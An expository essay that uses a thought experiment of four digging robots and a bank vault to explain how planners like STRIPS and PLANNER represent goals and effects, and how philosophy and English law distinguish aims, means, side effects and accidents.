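# Intended and accidental effects in planning systems: why a robot that stumbles on gold is not robbing a bank

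## The gold example and how a planning program works

A planning program, or planner, takes descriptions of the present situation and a desired one, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the first to the second. A robot or other machine can then carry out the sequence. Nearly every action has effects besides the one it was chosen for. The program can predict some of these and not others, and occasionally one of them happens to be something that was already a goal of the program. To distinguish intended effects from accidental ones, we need a notion of what an action is *for*, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by intention. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990), a survey of some thirty years of work, lists reasoning about intentions among the problems that planning research brought into artificial intelligence.

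### Four robots and a bank vault

Suppose a robot, which we will call the cable robot, has to run a cable underground from point A to point B. As it digs a tunnel, it reaches a bank vault that is not on its map. The drill breaks through the vault floor, and gold falls into a basket on the robot's back. The robot returns to A for the cable, lays it, and stops at B with the gold still in the basket.

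A second machine, the robber robot, has the goal of getting the gold. Its map shows the vault, and it digs the same tunnel to reach it. It then runs a cable through the tunnel so that the digging will pass for utility work. Its motors turn exactly as the cable robot's did, and it too stops at B with a cable behind it and gold in its basket. But only the robber robot is stealing, even though the cable robot has also damaged a vault and somebody will have to return the gold.

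Two variations make the case harder. The indifferent robot has the cable robot's task and the robber robot's map. Its program predicts that the gold will fall in, and it digs anyway because nothing in its task concerns gold. The lucky robot has two goals, to lay the cable and to get some gold, but it has no plan for getting gold and no information about the vault. While it is digging for the cable, the gold drops into its basket.

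| Robot | Is gold among its goals? | Does it expect the gold to fall in? | Does it dig in order to get the gold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable robot | No | No | No |
| Indifferent robot | No | Yes | No |
| Robber robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky robot | Yes | No | No |

The robots are imaginary, and the mental words in the table have narrow meanings. "The robot wants the gold" means only that its program has "gold in the basket" as a goal, and "the robot expects the gold" means only that its prediction of the state after digging includes that fact. Whether such a machine could want or intend anything in a fuller sense is a separate question.

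### States, goals and actions

A *state* is the way the world is at one moment. A planner represents a state as a collection of facts, such as "the robot is at A" and "the basket is empty". A *goal* is a description of a state of affairs that the program is set to make true. For the planner STRIPS, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, chose to write both in the notation of formal logic. One of their examples is the task "push a box to place b", which becomes the formula

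∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b))

or in words, "there is something that is a box and is at b". Any box will do. The verb has also gone: the task was to push, and the formula describes only where a box has to be at the end.

An *action*, as a planner represents it, has *preconditions*, which are the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. Hendler and colleagues illustrate this with a robot hand that picks up a block. The block must be on the table, nothing may be on top of it, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards all three of those facts are false and a new one is true, namely that the hand is holding the block. In the STRIPS style the effects therefore come as two lists, one of facts to delete and one of facts to add. If S is the current collection of facts and the preconditions hold in S, the next state is

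S′ = (S without the delete list) together with the add list.

Anything that neither list mentions stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention to avoid the laborious approach of an earlier system, which treated planning purely as theorem proving. In that system, the programmer had to supply extra axioms for what an action leaves unchanged, such as that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. The problem of representing what does not change is known as the frame problem.

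The cable robot needs three actions. At the start, the robot and the drum of cable are at A, and the basket is empty.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | robot at A | tunnel from A to B; robot at B | robot at A |
| Return | robot at B; tunnel from A to B | robot at A | robot at B |
| Lay | robot at A; drum at A; tunnel from A to B | cable from A to B; robot at B | robot at A |

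The goal is "cable from A to B". Working backwards from it, the planner looks for an action that adds this fact and finds Lay. Two of Lay's preconditions already hold, but there is no tunnel. So "tunnel from A to B" becomes a *subgoal*, a goal that the planner adopts because reaching it helps to reach another. Dig adds the tunnel but leaves the robot at the wrong end, so "robot at A", a precondition of Lay that held at the start, is no longer true. It becomes a subgoal as well, and Return achieves it. The result is the sequence Dig, Return, Lay. This is a *plan*, a sequence of actions that the program chooses because it predicts that they will make the goal true.

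The program can check the plan by working out which facts would hold after each action, a process Hendler and colleagues call temporal projection. After Dig, the drum is at A, the basket is empty, a tunnel runs from A to B, and the robot is at B. Return puts the robot back at A. Lay adds the cable and leaves the robot at B again. The final set of facts includes the goal, so the plan is a solution. It also includes "basket empty", since no action deleted it.

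Working backwards is one of several ways to find a plan. *Notes on Planning*, a University of Rochester student handout, calls it regression planning and also describes forward planning, which starts from the present state and tries out actions until it reaches the goal. The crudest forward search applies every possible action to the initial state, then every possible action to each of the results, and so on. Nilsson and Fikes rejected that method for STRIPS because the tree of possible states would grow too large. They borrowed a strategy from an older program, the General Problem Solver, which finds the difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an action relevant to reducing it. The choice between these methods is usually a matter of speed, but it also bears on purposes. The backward search above added Dig to the plan because of one particular effect, the tunnel,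 whereas a crude forward search would find the same three steps without ever picking Dig for a particular purpose.

### Planning and execution

The planner does all of this before the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes warn readers not to confuse the operator, which is the description of an action that the planner applies to its model of the world, with the routine, which is the code that makes the robot act. Applying Dig changes facts in a computer's memory, while running the digging routine makes a hole in the ground. Planning is the search for a sequence of operators, and *execution* is the running of the corresponding routines. Munson (1971) makes the same distinction in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* for a practical reason. A robot's software cannot fully model the world outside, so the robot has to monitor whether its plan is working.

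The methods described so far suit what the University of Rochester handout calls a closed world, where the planner knows of everything relevant and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. The cable robot does not operate in such a world. It plans as if the vault were not there, and when it stops at B its model still contains "basket empty" while the basket is full of gold. The indifferent robot's model includes the gold, because its description of Dig for this route has "gold in the basket" on the add list and "basket empty" on the delete list. Its plan is still the same as the cable robot's, because neither Return nor Lay requires an empty basket.

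Fikes and Nilsson, who designed STRIPS, recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) that the state after execution often differed from the one the planner expected, because of faults in the robot's model of the world, in the parts it acted with, or in both. They add that an exact match is rare and unnecessary, since most features of a situation make no difference to whether the rest of the plan will work. For the cable robot, the contents of the basket are such a feature. If its program checks after each step only for the facts that the remaining steps and the goal depend on, it will find the tunnel in place, go back for the cable and finish the job, and it will never record the gold. That is good design for laying cables, but it means an unplanned effect can be large, and matter greatly to the bank, without counting as an error for the program.

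### Robot problem solving around 1970

Much of this vocabulary took shape in two American laboratories, both funded by the Pentagon's research agency ARPA. According to Nilsson's *Shakey The Robot* (1984), a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on a mobile robot from 1966 through 1972. The robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers, and it pushed large boxes about in a set of rooms. Fikes and Nilsson explain that it became known as Shakey because its camera shook whenever it moved. The page *1967* on the history site Cyberneticzoo describes a test from October 1969 in which Shakey was told to push a box off a platform. Shakey had no arm and could not reach the box from the floor, so it found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up it and pushed the box off. Placing the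 ramp against the platform was a subgoal that was not part of the command. STRIPS came a year later and was still being built when Nilsson and Fikes described it in October 1970.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hewitt (1969), in *PLANNER*, presented a programming language for robots in which a program could set goals and dismiss them once they were satisfied. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, intended to rebuild several of the laboratory's projects around it, and their immediate aims included handling physical objects under visual control. They explain how PLANNER treated goals with the statement "A implies B", which it could take as an instruction to record B whenever A turned up, or as advice to try A as a subgoal when B was the goal. The laboratory had a smaller version, MICRO-PLANNER, for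 everyday use. *Description and Theoretical Analysis (Using Schemata) of PLANNER* (Hewitt, 1972), which followed in April 1972, describes the full language at length.

These groups wanted machines that could carry out tasks in a room full of boxes or blocks. They weren't trying to distinguish a theft from an accident, but their programs contained what one would need to do so: goals, predicted effects and reasons for choosing one action over another.

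### Three questions

The four robots make the same movements and end in the same states, so the difference between them must lie in their programs' goals, the effects the programs predicted, and the connection, if any, between the gold and the decision to dig. We already have ordinary words for some of these differences. The gold is the robber robot's aim, and the tunnel is its means. For the indifferent robot the gold is a foreseen side effect, and for the cable robot it is an accident. The lucky robot is harder to classify because it had the gold as a goal but got it by accident.

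Hendler and colleagues count a plan as a solution if its steps are possible from the initial state and the goal is true after execution. This standard doesn't apply to the lucky robot, which had no plan for getting gold. Judged only by whether the goal is true at the end, the lucky robot has succeeded at getting gold as fully as the robber robot. That test may be enough for an owner who only cares about having the gold, but it is a poor guide to which robot to send out again. Only the robber robot has a method, which has some chance of working at the next vault.

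The third question is what a program must store so that it, or somebody inspecting it, can tell these cases apart. The first two columns of the table show that a list of goals and a list of predictions are enough for the four robots as described, but they are not enough in general. If the lucky robot had a map showing the vault, it would have gold among its goals, predict that digging would bring the gold down, and dig. Whether it was digging for the gold, the cable or both would depend on how Dig got into its plan, which neither list records. A planner that works backwards has this information when it picks Dig to satisfy a particular subgoal, but it may discard it once the plan is complete. The philosopher Aaron Sloman thought an intelligent system should keep it. *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (Sloman, 1978) sketches a mind with a separate index that connects each process under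 way to its purposes, partly so that the system can cope when an action it started for one purpose accidentally achieves another.

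## Aims, means, side effects and accidents

An effect of an action is an *aim* if the agent acts for its sake, and a *means* if the agent brings it about because it leads to the aim. It is a *foreseen side effect* if the agent expects it but does not seek it as an aim or a means, and an *accident* if the agent neither seeks nor expects it. These terms always refer to a particular action by a particular agent. The tunnel is a means for both the robber robot and the cable robot, though their aims differ. If either program also predicts a heap of earth at A, the heap is a foreseen side effect.

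The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made nearly the same distinctions in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He calls a consequence *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act, and *obliquely* intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but that prospect did not help cause the act. A directly intentional consequence is *ultimately* intentional if the prospect of it would have been enough on its own to make the person act, and *mediately* intentional if it attracted the person only because it would lead to something else. His example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. Bentham varies what Tyrrel had in mind, and the resulting cases closely match those of the robots.

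| What Tyrrel had in mind | Bentham's term | Term used here | Matching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| He never thought of the king's death | Unintentional | Accident | The gold, for the cable robot |
| He aimed at the stag, but saw that he was as likely to kill the king | Obliquely intentional | Foreseen side effect | The gold, for the indifferent robot |
| He killed the king out of hatred | Ultimately intentional | Aim | The gold, for the robber robot |
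| He killed the king in order to plunder the body | Mediately intentional | Means | The tunnel, for the robber robot |

The lucky robot's gold is an accident too, even though gold was one of its goals, because the robot neither dug for it nor expected it. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, describes a similar case. A man on his afternoon walk is thinking how much he wants to meet Pat, and he meets her because she happens to be on the same path. He had no idea she might be there, so he did not walk that way intending to meet her.

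An agent can want and expect an effect without aiming at it. Duff imagines a teacher who gives Pat's essay a failing grade, knows that this will hurt her, and is glad because she has annoyed him all term. He may still have given the grade only because the essay deserved it. Duff's test is whether the action would have failed if the expected effect had not come about. If Pat shrugs off the grade and the teacher has still done what he set out to do, her hurt feelings would have been a side effect, though a welcome one. For a lucky robot with a map of the vault, the test works only if we know what the robot was digging for, because the digging can succeed even if one of the robot's goals is not met.

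### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the question "Why?" to bring out an agent's aims and means. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of that question applies, where the answer sought is a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made him jump has given a cause, not a purpose. Replying "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question, but replying "For no particular reason" does not, so an action can be intentional without any further aim.

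Anscombe's main example, which the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints, is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live. Somebody has poisoned the source and has told the man so, explaining that better people will take power if the leaders die. If we keep asking the man why he is doing what he is doing, we learn that he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer gives his intention in the step before it, and the last gives his intention in the whole series. His arm also casts a shadow that looks like a face, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Asked why he is beating out that rhythm, he would probably say that he hadn't noticed it.

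We can ask each robot Anscombe's question, "Why?" The robber robot runs its drill to make a tunnel, makes the tunnel to reach the vault, and reaches the vault to get the gold. The cable robot runs its drill to make a tunnel and makes the tunnel to lay the cable, so its answers don't include gold. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, points out that the answers to "Why?" come in the reverse of the order in which an agent reasons from end to means. The backward search for the cable robot's plan ran from the cable to Dig, so the answers run from Dig to the cable. A program that kept a record of its search could therefore answer Anscombe's question by retracing it.

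Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". The indifferent robot is in the same position, with gold in place of poison. She holds that his answer is not the kind that marks an action as intentional. In the entry *Intention* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, a paid pumper who carries on after realizing that the water is poisoned counts as poisoning the inhabitants intentionally, even though he did not intend or desire the harm. Both sides can agree that the poisoning is neither his aim nor his means, but they disagree about how broadly the word "intentionally" applies. Duff treats *intended* action as the core notion and *intentional* action as an extension of it.

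The agent's answer may also be unreliable. Anscombe herself asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by what he says they are. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, adds that people sometimes deceive themselves about why they act, and that someone trying to make ten carbon copies at once may be doing so intentionally without knowing it until he checks. He concludes that her criteria fail to mark off the class of intentional actions, though he keeps the weaker claim that anyone who does something intentionally is doing at least one thing that he believes he is doing. With a robot, we can also examine the program. An on-screen message that the robot dug "to lay the cable" is good evidence of its aim only if the message comes from the process that selected the digging.

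### One event, many descriptions

Anscombe's account depends on the fact that one action can have many true descriptions. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but it is intentional only under the first description. So when we ask whether he acted intentionally, we have to say which description we mean.

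The American philosopher Donald Davidson connected these descriptions with reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held in 1963 that to state the intention with which someone acts is to redescribe the action in terms of a "primary reason". This reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out the resulting conditions. A person S does A with the intention of doing B if and only if

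1. S has a favourable attitude towards doing B;
2. S believes that by doing A, S will do B;
3. this attitude and this belief cause S to do A in the right way.

The words "in the right way" exclude deviant causal chains, in which a reason leads to the desired result by a fluke.

If A is running the drill and B is digging a tunnel, the cable robot meets the conditions, in the narrow sense in which a program has attitudes and beliefs. If B is emptying the vault instead, the robot fails the first two. Yet the drill ran only once, and digging the tunnel and emptying the vault were the same event. If the digging was loud, so was the emptying, because loudness belongs to the event however we describe it. But even if the digging was intentional, it doesn't follow that the emptying was.

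The indifferent robot also does not empty the vault intentionally, but for a different reason. Its program has the information that running the drill will bring the gold down, so it meets the second condition. But it has no favourable attitude towards emptying the vault, and the prediction played no part in the choice to dig. Ignorance of a description is therefore only one reason an action may be unintended under it.

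Philosophers disagree about how many actions there are in such a case. Davidson held that all our actions are bodily movements and that the rest is up to nature. Duff thinks it is a mistake to look for "the action itself", just as it would be to ask whether a storm that damages a roof is one event or one for every broken tile. In his view, what counts as the action and what counts as its consequences depend on the description we choose. This disagreement matters little for the robots, because on both views an agent intends an action under a particular description.

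### Stealing, burglary and robbery

An aim is part of the meaning of "stealing" and "robbing", whereas "digging" and "emptying" can describe what happened without implying that anyone wanted it. Anscombe thought that many of our descriptions of what people do are, in form, descriptions of carried-out intentions, and she seems to have held that nobody can pay, hire or marry except intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry disputes this for all three verbs. Theft leaves less room for dispute, at least in law, because legislators have written the aim into its definition.

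Under the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to another "with the intention of permanently depriving the other of it", whether or not the thief hopes to gain from it. A robber must steal and, immediately before or at the time, use force on a person or put someone in fear of immediate force *in order to* steal. In *Vinall & Anor v R*, the court gave "steal" the same meaning in robbery as in theft, so a robber must also intend to deprive the owner permanently.

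The robber robot drills through a floor and takes gold from an unoccupied vault. Because it frightens nobody, this isn't robbery in law, and "robbing a bank" is a loose expression for theft or burglary. A person commits burglary by entering a building, or part of one, as a trespasser with intent to steal, or by stealing or attempting to steal after entering as a trespasser. Intending certain other crimes, such as unlawful damage to the building, can also make a trespasser a burglar. If the charge rests on entering with intent, the offence is complete on entry. Duff notes that a burglar is still guilty if something prevents the theft, as is a thief if the owner gets the property back.

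Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that algorithms have no legal personality and so cannot commit crimes. We can only ask what crime, if any, a human would have committed by making the same movements for the same reasons. A person in the robber robot's place would have committed theft and very probably burglary, while a person in the cable robot's place would have committed neither, as long as he did not know he had the gold.

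Suppose the cable robot notices the gold when it reaches B and drives off with it. Under section 3 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a person who has come by property innocently can still appropriate it later, by keeping it or dealing with it as its owner. If he does so dishonestly and intends to deprive the bank of the gold permanently, he becomes a thief at that point. A finder may have a defence if he believes the owner cannot be found by taking reasonable steps, but this is unlikely to help someone who finds gold in a bank vault.

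The later theft does not change the purpose of the digging, and the gold still arrived by accident. But driving away is a second action with its own purpose. In planning terms, the robot's program has acquired the goal of having the gold somewhere else and has chosen an action to achieve it. A robot that stops at B without registering the gold has the same cargo, but it isn't *keeping* the gold in the sense that matters for theft. Whether the person in this story is also a burglar depends on whether he entered as a trespasser when he did not know there was a building above him.

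### Accidents and mistakes

The definition of an accident used so far covers two kinds of mishap that people often distinguish in ordinary speech. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin illustrated the difference in "A Plea for Excuses", his 1956 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, with a story that The Spectator's *The philosophical puzzles of the British Socrates* retells. Your donkey and mine graze in the same field, and I decide to shoot mine. If I fire, walk over to the body and find that it is your donkey, I have shot it by mistake. If I aim at my donkey, but it moves as I pull the trigger and the bullet hits yours, I have shot yours by accident.

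A robot that brings back the wrong box may have done so by mistake or by accident. Suppose it has to fetch box 7. If its camera misreads a label and the robot grips box 1, it has taken the wrong box by mistake. The movement went as planned, and the action was intentional under the description "gripping the box in front of the robot", but not under "gripping box 1". If the robot identifies box 7 correctly but its hand slips and catches the box beside it, it has taken the wrong box by accident. The distinction is useful for repairs, because a better gripper would not help a robot that misreads labels. It also fits Fikes and Nilsson's finding with Shakey that unexpected results could come from the robot's model of the world or from the parts it acted with.

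The cable robot's break-in is hard to classify as either a mistake or an accident. Its drill went where the program sent it, but the map was wrong, which suggests a mistake. Yet the robot did not take the vault for something else, as I took your donkey for mine. It had no information about the vault, and most people would say that it broke in by accident. Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, tests Austin's distinction on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake, and finds that the events both challenge and vindicate the distinction. For a robot, recording which belief was false or which movement failed may be more informative than insisting on one of Austin's two words.

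### Near-certain side effects

Lawyers still speak of oblique intention, but English judges now set a stricter standard than Bentham's. In Bentham's example, Tyrrel thought he was as likely to kill the king as the stag. According to Ashton, the direction from the murder case *R v Woollin* allows juries in England and Wales to infer the necessary intention from foresight only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realized this. Tyrrel's even chance would not be enough, although taking it might well be reckless.

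The usual example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He knows that the passengers will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Their deaths do nothing to get him the money, so they are neither his aim nor his means, but Ashton explains that defendants cannot excuse a result merely because it accompanied their real purpose. Under the American Model Penal Code, which many states have adapted, someone acts *purposely* if causing the result is his conscious object, and *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.

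The bomb may fail to go off, which creates a difficulty for a simple test of likelihood. Let *a* be the planting of the bomb, *g* the explosion that the man wants, and *e* the death of the passengers. A simple test asks whether he believes that

P(*e* | *a*) ≈ 1,

that is, whether death is nearly certain once he has planted the bomb. If he gives the bomb only a one-in-ten chance of exploding, the answer is no. A definition that the Law Commission proposed in 1993 asks instead what would happen in the ordinary course of events if he *succeeded* in his purpose. That is roughly the condition

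P(*e* | *a* and *g*) ≈ 1,

and he meets it even with an unreliable bomb. Ashton also reports a proposed exception for people who act to avoid the very kind of result in question. A father who throws his child from a burning house knows that the fall will cause serious injury, but he is trying to save the child from a worse one.

These thresholds apply only to side effects. An assassin who fires from a great distance, expecting to miss, still directly intends to kill the victim. Means also count as directly intended, however the agent feels about them. Ashton cites the case of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

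Duff distinguishes intended effects from those that are only expected. He discusses a Mrs Hyam, who set fire to a Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town and foresaw that people were likely to be hurt or killed. Her aim was to frighten Mrs Booth, and the fire was her means. Her plan would not have failed if everyone had escaped unharmed, so on Duff's account she did not act with the intention of killing, whatever her responsibility for a death. The same distinction separates the philosopher Michael Bratman's two bombers. It also matters to the moral principle of double effect, which is stricter about harm as a means than about harm as a side effect.

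If being nearly certain of an effect counts as intending it, a person in the indifferent robot's place would have damaged the vault intentionally. It is less clear that he would have stolen anything, because he could expect gold to land in a basket without expecting the bank to lose it for good. He might intend to hand it back at B.

### Knobe's chairman

People who are not lawyers also call some side effects intentional, but near certainty does not explain which ones. The philosopher Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave people short stories about the chairman of a company. In one version, which Machery (2008) reprints in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, the vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment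 and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. The other version is the same except that the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

In Knobe's experiment, 82% of those who read the harm version said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the help version said that he helped it intentionally. Another pair of stories with the same structure gave similar results, and later studies have repeatedly found that people judge bad side effects to be more intentional than good ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

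Knobe concluded that moral considerations play an important part in how people use the word "intentionally". His critics Adams and Steadman accepted this as a claim about ordinary language but were wary of drawing conclusions from usage. People may call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, and because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. If so, the experiment measures both what people think intention is and what they are willing to imply.

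Other explanations rely on differences between the stories besides praise and blame. Harm to the environment can seem like a drawback that the chairman accepts in return for profit, while a benefit to the environment has no drawback for him to accept. Or the difference may lie in norms, the subject of *Norms and the Knobe effect* (Holton, 2011). Knowingly breaking a norm may be enough to break it intentionally, but a person would have to be guided by a norm to follow it intentionally, and the chairman who helps the environment is not. The wording could matter as well. In Knobe's abstract summary of the case, the chairman only foresees an effect and doesn't care about it, whereas in the story a colleague tells him about the harm and he dismisses it to the colleague's face.

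A purely structural definition of intentional action uses only the agent's goals, its predictions and the links through which it chose what to do. The two chairmen are alike in these respects, since both aim at profit and expect the change in the environment as a side effect. Under such a definition, the two side effects must therefore be classified the same way, which contradicts most people's judgment about one of them. Adding the lawyers' threshold of certainty does not help, because the two effects are equally certain.

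But the definition of an aim still holds, because neither chairman started the program for the sake of the environment. If an indifferent robot's tunnel would drain a neighbour's flooded cellar instead of emptying a vault, the robot's program would still predict the draining and choose the tunnel for the cable. The program could report what the robot was digging for without information about which effects are harmful or forbidden, but a designer would probably have to add that information to reproduce the way people use "intentionally".

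## What PLANNER and STRIPS recorded about goals and effects

PLANNER and STRIPS both had explicit goals and represented an action as a change in a collection of facts. Their designers did not set out to distinguish intended effects from accidental ones, but a program in either system held much of the information needed to do so while it was searching for a plan. Most of that information was lost once the plan was complete, unless a programmer had arranged to keep it.

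### Assertions, goals and procedures

Winograd's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), introduces PLANNER with the argument that Turing is human and all humans are fallible, so Turing is fallible. A PLANNER program stores simple facts as *assertions* in a database, so the first premise becomes the assertion (HUMAN TURING). The second becomes a procedure, which PLANNER's users called a theorem. It amounts to the instruction "to establish that x is fallible, establish that x is human".

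A *goal statement* gives PLANNER a pattern, such as (FALLIBLE TURING). PLANNER first searches the database for a matching assertion. If it finds one, the goal succeeds. Otherwise it looks for a procedure whose heading matches the pattern and runs it. For (FALLIBLE TURING), the procedure sets up a second goal, (HUMAN TURING), which matches an assertion, so both goals succeed. The goal statement does not have to name the procedure, although it can include advice about which procedures to try and in what order. Winograd compares it to an instruction to "Call a subroutine which will achieve the desired result at this point".

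Other procedures respond to changes in the database. An *antecedent* procedure runs when the program adds a matching assertion, and an *erasing* procedure runs when the program removes one. For example, when a program records that someone likes poetry, an antecedent procedure can add that they are human. In a robot program, when a block moves, such procedures replace the old assertion about what was supporting it with the new one. Because these procedures can add facts that weren't part of any goal, they are a natural way to represent side effects.

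PLANNER also has to recover from bad choices. Suppose the database contains the assertions that Turing and Socrates are human and that Socrates is Greek, and the program has to find a fallible Greek. PLANNER may try Turing first and establish that he is fallible, but fail to establish that he is Greek. It then *backtracks* to the last point where it made a choice, takes Socrates instead, and succeeds. PLANNER chose Turing inside a procedure that had already finished, so it must keep information about finished procedures as well as current ones. Hewitt explains that the language maintains the hierarchy of earlier activations so that a program can return to any previous state. As it backtracks, PLANNER removes the assertions it has added and restores those it has erased.

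Winograd's program backtracks before anything moves, so it doesn't have to undo physical actions that are hard to reverse, such as digging a hole. A goal of moving the hand only adds a movement to the plan, and PLANNER removes that movement if a later goal fails. PLANNER backtracks only when a goal fails, so an unwelcome side effect doesn't change the plan unless a later goal statement or test depends on it.

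### Tracing two goals through one tunnel

Five procedures, in simplified notation, are enough to plan for the cable and the gold.

| Procedure | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| LAY-CABLE | A goal matches (CABLE x y) | Sets the goals (TUNNEL x y), (AT ROBOT x) and (AT DRUM x); then adds (CABLE x y), moves the robot to y in the database, and puts Lay in the plan |
| DIG-TUNNEL | A goal matches (TUNNEL x y) | Sets the goal (AT ROBOT x); then adds (TUNNEL x y), moves the robot to y in the database, and puts Dig in the plan |
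| GO-BACK | A goal matches (AT ROBOT x) | Looks in the database for a tunnel from x to the robot's position; then moves the robot to x in the database and puts Return in the plan |
| GET-GOLD | A goal matches (IN GOLD BASKET) | Looks in the database for a route with a vault above it, (VAULT-ABOVE x y); then sets the goal (TUNNEL x y) |
| GOLD-FALLS | The program adds (TUNNEL x y) | If (VAULT-ABOVE x y) is in the database, erases (EMPTY BASKET) and adds (IN GOLD BASKET) |

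The cable robot starts with (AT ROBOT A), (AT DRUM A) and (EMPTY BASKET) in its database and the single goal (CABLE A B). While PLANNER works on this goal, it keeps a stack of active goals, which are the goals it has started but not finished.

| Active goals, outermost first | What happens |
|---|---|
| (CABLE A B) | No assertion matches, so PLANNER runs LAY-CABLE |
| (CABLE A B), (TUNNEL A B) | No assertion matches, so PLANNER runs DIG-TUNNEL |
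| (CABLE A B), (TUNNEL A B), (AT ROBOT A) | An assertion matches, and the goal succeeds at once |
| (CABLE A B), (TUNNEL A B) | DIG-TUNNEL updates the database and puts Dig in the plan |
| (CABLE A B), (AT ROBOT A) | The robot is now at B, so PLANNER runs GO-BACK, which puts Return in the plan |
| (CABLE A B), (AT DRUM A) | An assertion matches, and the goal succeeds at once |
| (CABLE A B) | LAY-CABLE updates the database and puts Lay in the plan |
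| None | The run is over |

When Dig enters the plan, the stack shows that Dig is meant to produce the tunnel, which is needed for the cable. At the end the stack is empty, and only the plan and a database remain. In the database, the robot is at B, the drum is at A, the basket is empty, and a tunnel and a cable run from A to B.

The robber robot has the same procedures, but its map shows the vault, so its database also contains (VAULT-ABOVE A B). Its program starts with the goal (IN GOLD BASKET). No assertion matches, so PLANNER runs GET-GOLD, which finds the route under the vault and sets the goal (TUNNEL A B). DIG-TUNNEL puts Dig in the plan and adds the tunnel to the database, which triggers GOLD-FALLS. The program then moves to the goal (CABLE A B), which is the robot's cover story. The tunnel is already in the database, so the program adds only Return and Lay to the plan.

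The indifferent robot has the same database, but its only goal is the cable. Its run is the same as the cable robot's, except that GOLD-FALLS adds the gold when the tunnel appears.

| | Indifferent robot | Robber robot |
|---|---|---|
| Active goals when Dig enters the plan | (CABLE A B), (TUNNEL A B) | (IN GOLD BASKET), (TUNNEL A B) |
| Finished plan | Dig, Return, Lay | Dig, Return, Lay |
| Is (IN GOLD BASKET) in the final database? | Yes | Yes |
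| Active goals at the end | None | None |

The final databases are also identical in every other respect. During the run, the two machines differ in the way that makes one of them a thief. To tell afterwards which one was the thief, somebody would need not only the plan and the database but also the top-level goals from the instructions that started each run.

### Goals that succeed at once

Two of the goals in the cable robot's run needed no action because the database already contained a matching assertion. Winograd points out that PLANNER uses one goal statement both to search the database and to carry out actions. A goal to clear the top of a block succeeds immediately if the database lists the block as clear, and otherwise starts a procedure that removes whatever is on it. This is sensible because the robot doesn't need to clear a block that has nothing on it.

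A PLANNER goal succeeds if a matching assertion is already in the database, however it got there. The programmer may have entered it at the start, a user may have typed it in, a procedure may have added it while working on another goal, or an antecedent procedure may have added it as a side effect. If the indifferent robot's program reached the goal (IN GOLD BASKET) after planning the tunnel for the cable, PLANNER would find the assertion that GOLD-FALLS had added, and the goal would succeed without adding anything to the plan. PLANNER would return the same result if it had just worked out how to rob the vault.

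The lucky robot has no map of the vault, so its program can detect the gold only through a sensor. Suppose a sensor in the basket adds the assertion (IN GOLD BASKET) when the gold lands. A goal statement that runs after that succeeds at once. The same statement would have failed before the digging, because PLANNER would have found neither a matching assertion nor a route for GET-GOLD to use.

A PLANNER program could have stored the missing information, because it could attach properties to an assertion. Winograd used these properties to mark assertions with the number of the sentence that had last mentioned them, so that his program could work out which objects a phrase like "the two blocks" referred to. A programmer could similarly have marked each assertion with the goal that PLANNER was pursuing when the assertion was added. PLANNER did not do this automatically, and a goal statement would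 not have checked the mark unless the programmer wrote it to.

### Sloman's verdict

One method Sloman (1978) recommends for analysing a concept is to write a program that is supposed to embody it, then see whether the concept aptly describes what the program does. His example is PLANNER. Some people had hoped that programs in the language would capture the essence of the concept of a goal or purpose, but he writes that the programs' behaviour "clearly quashed this hope".

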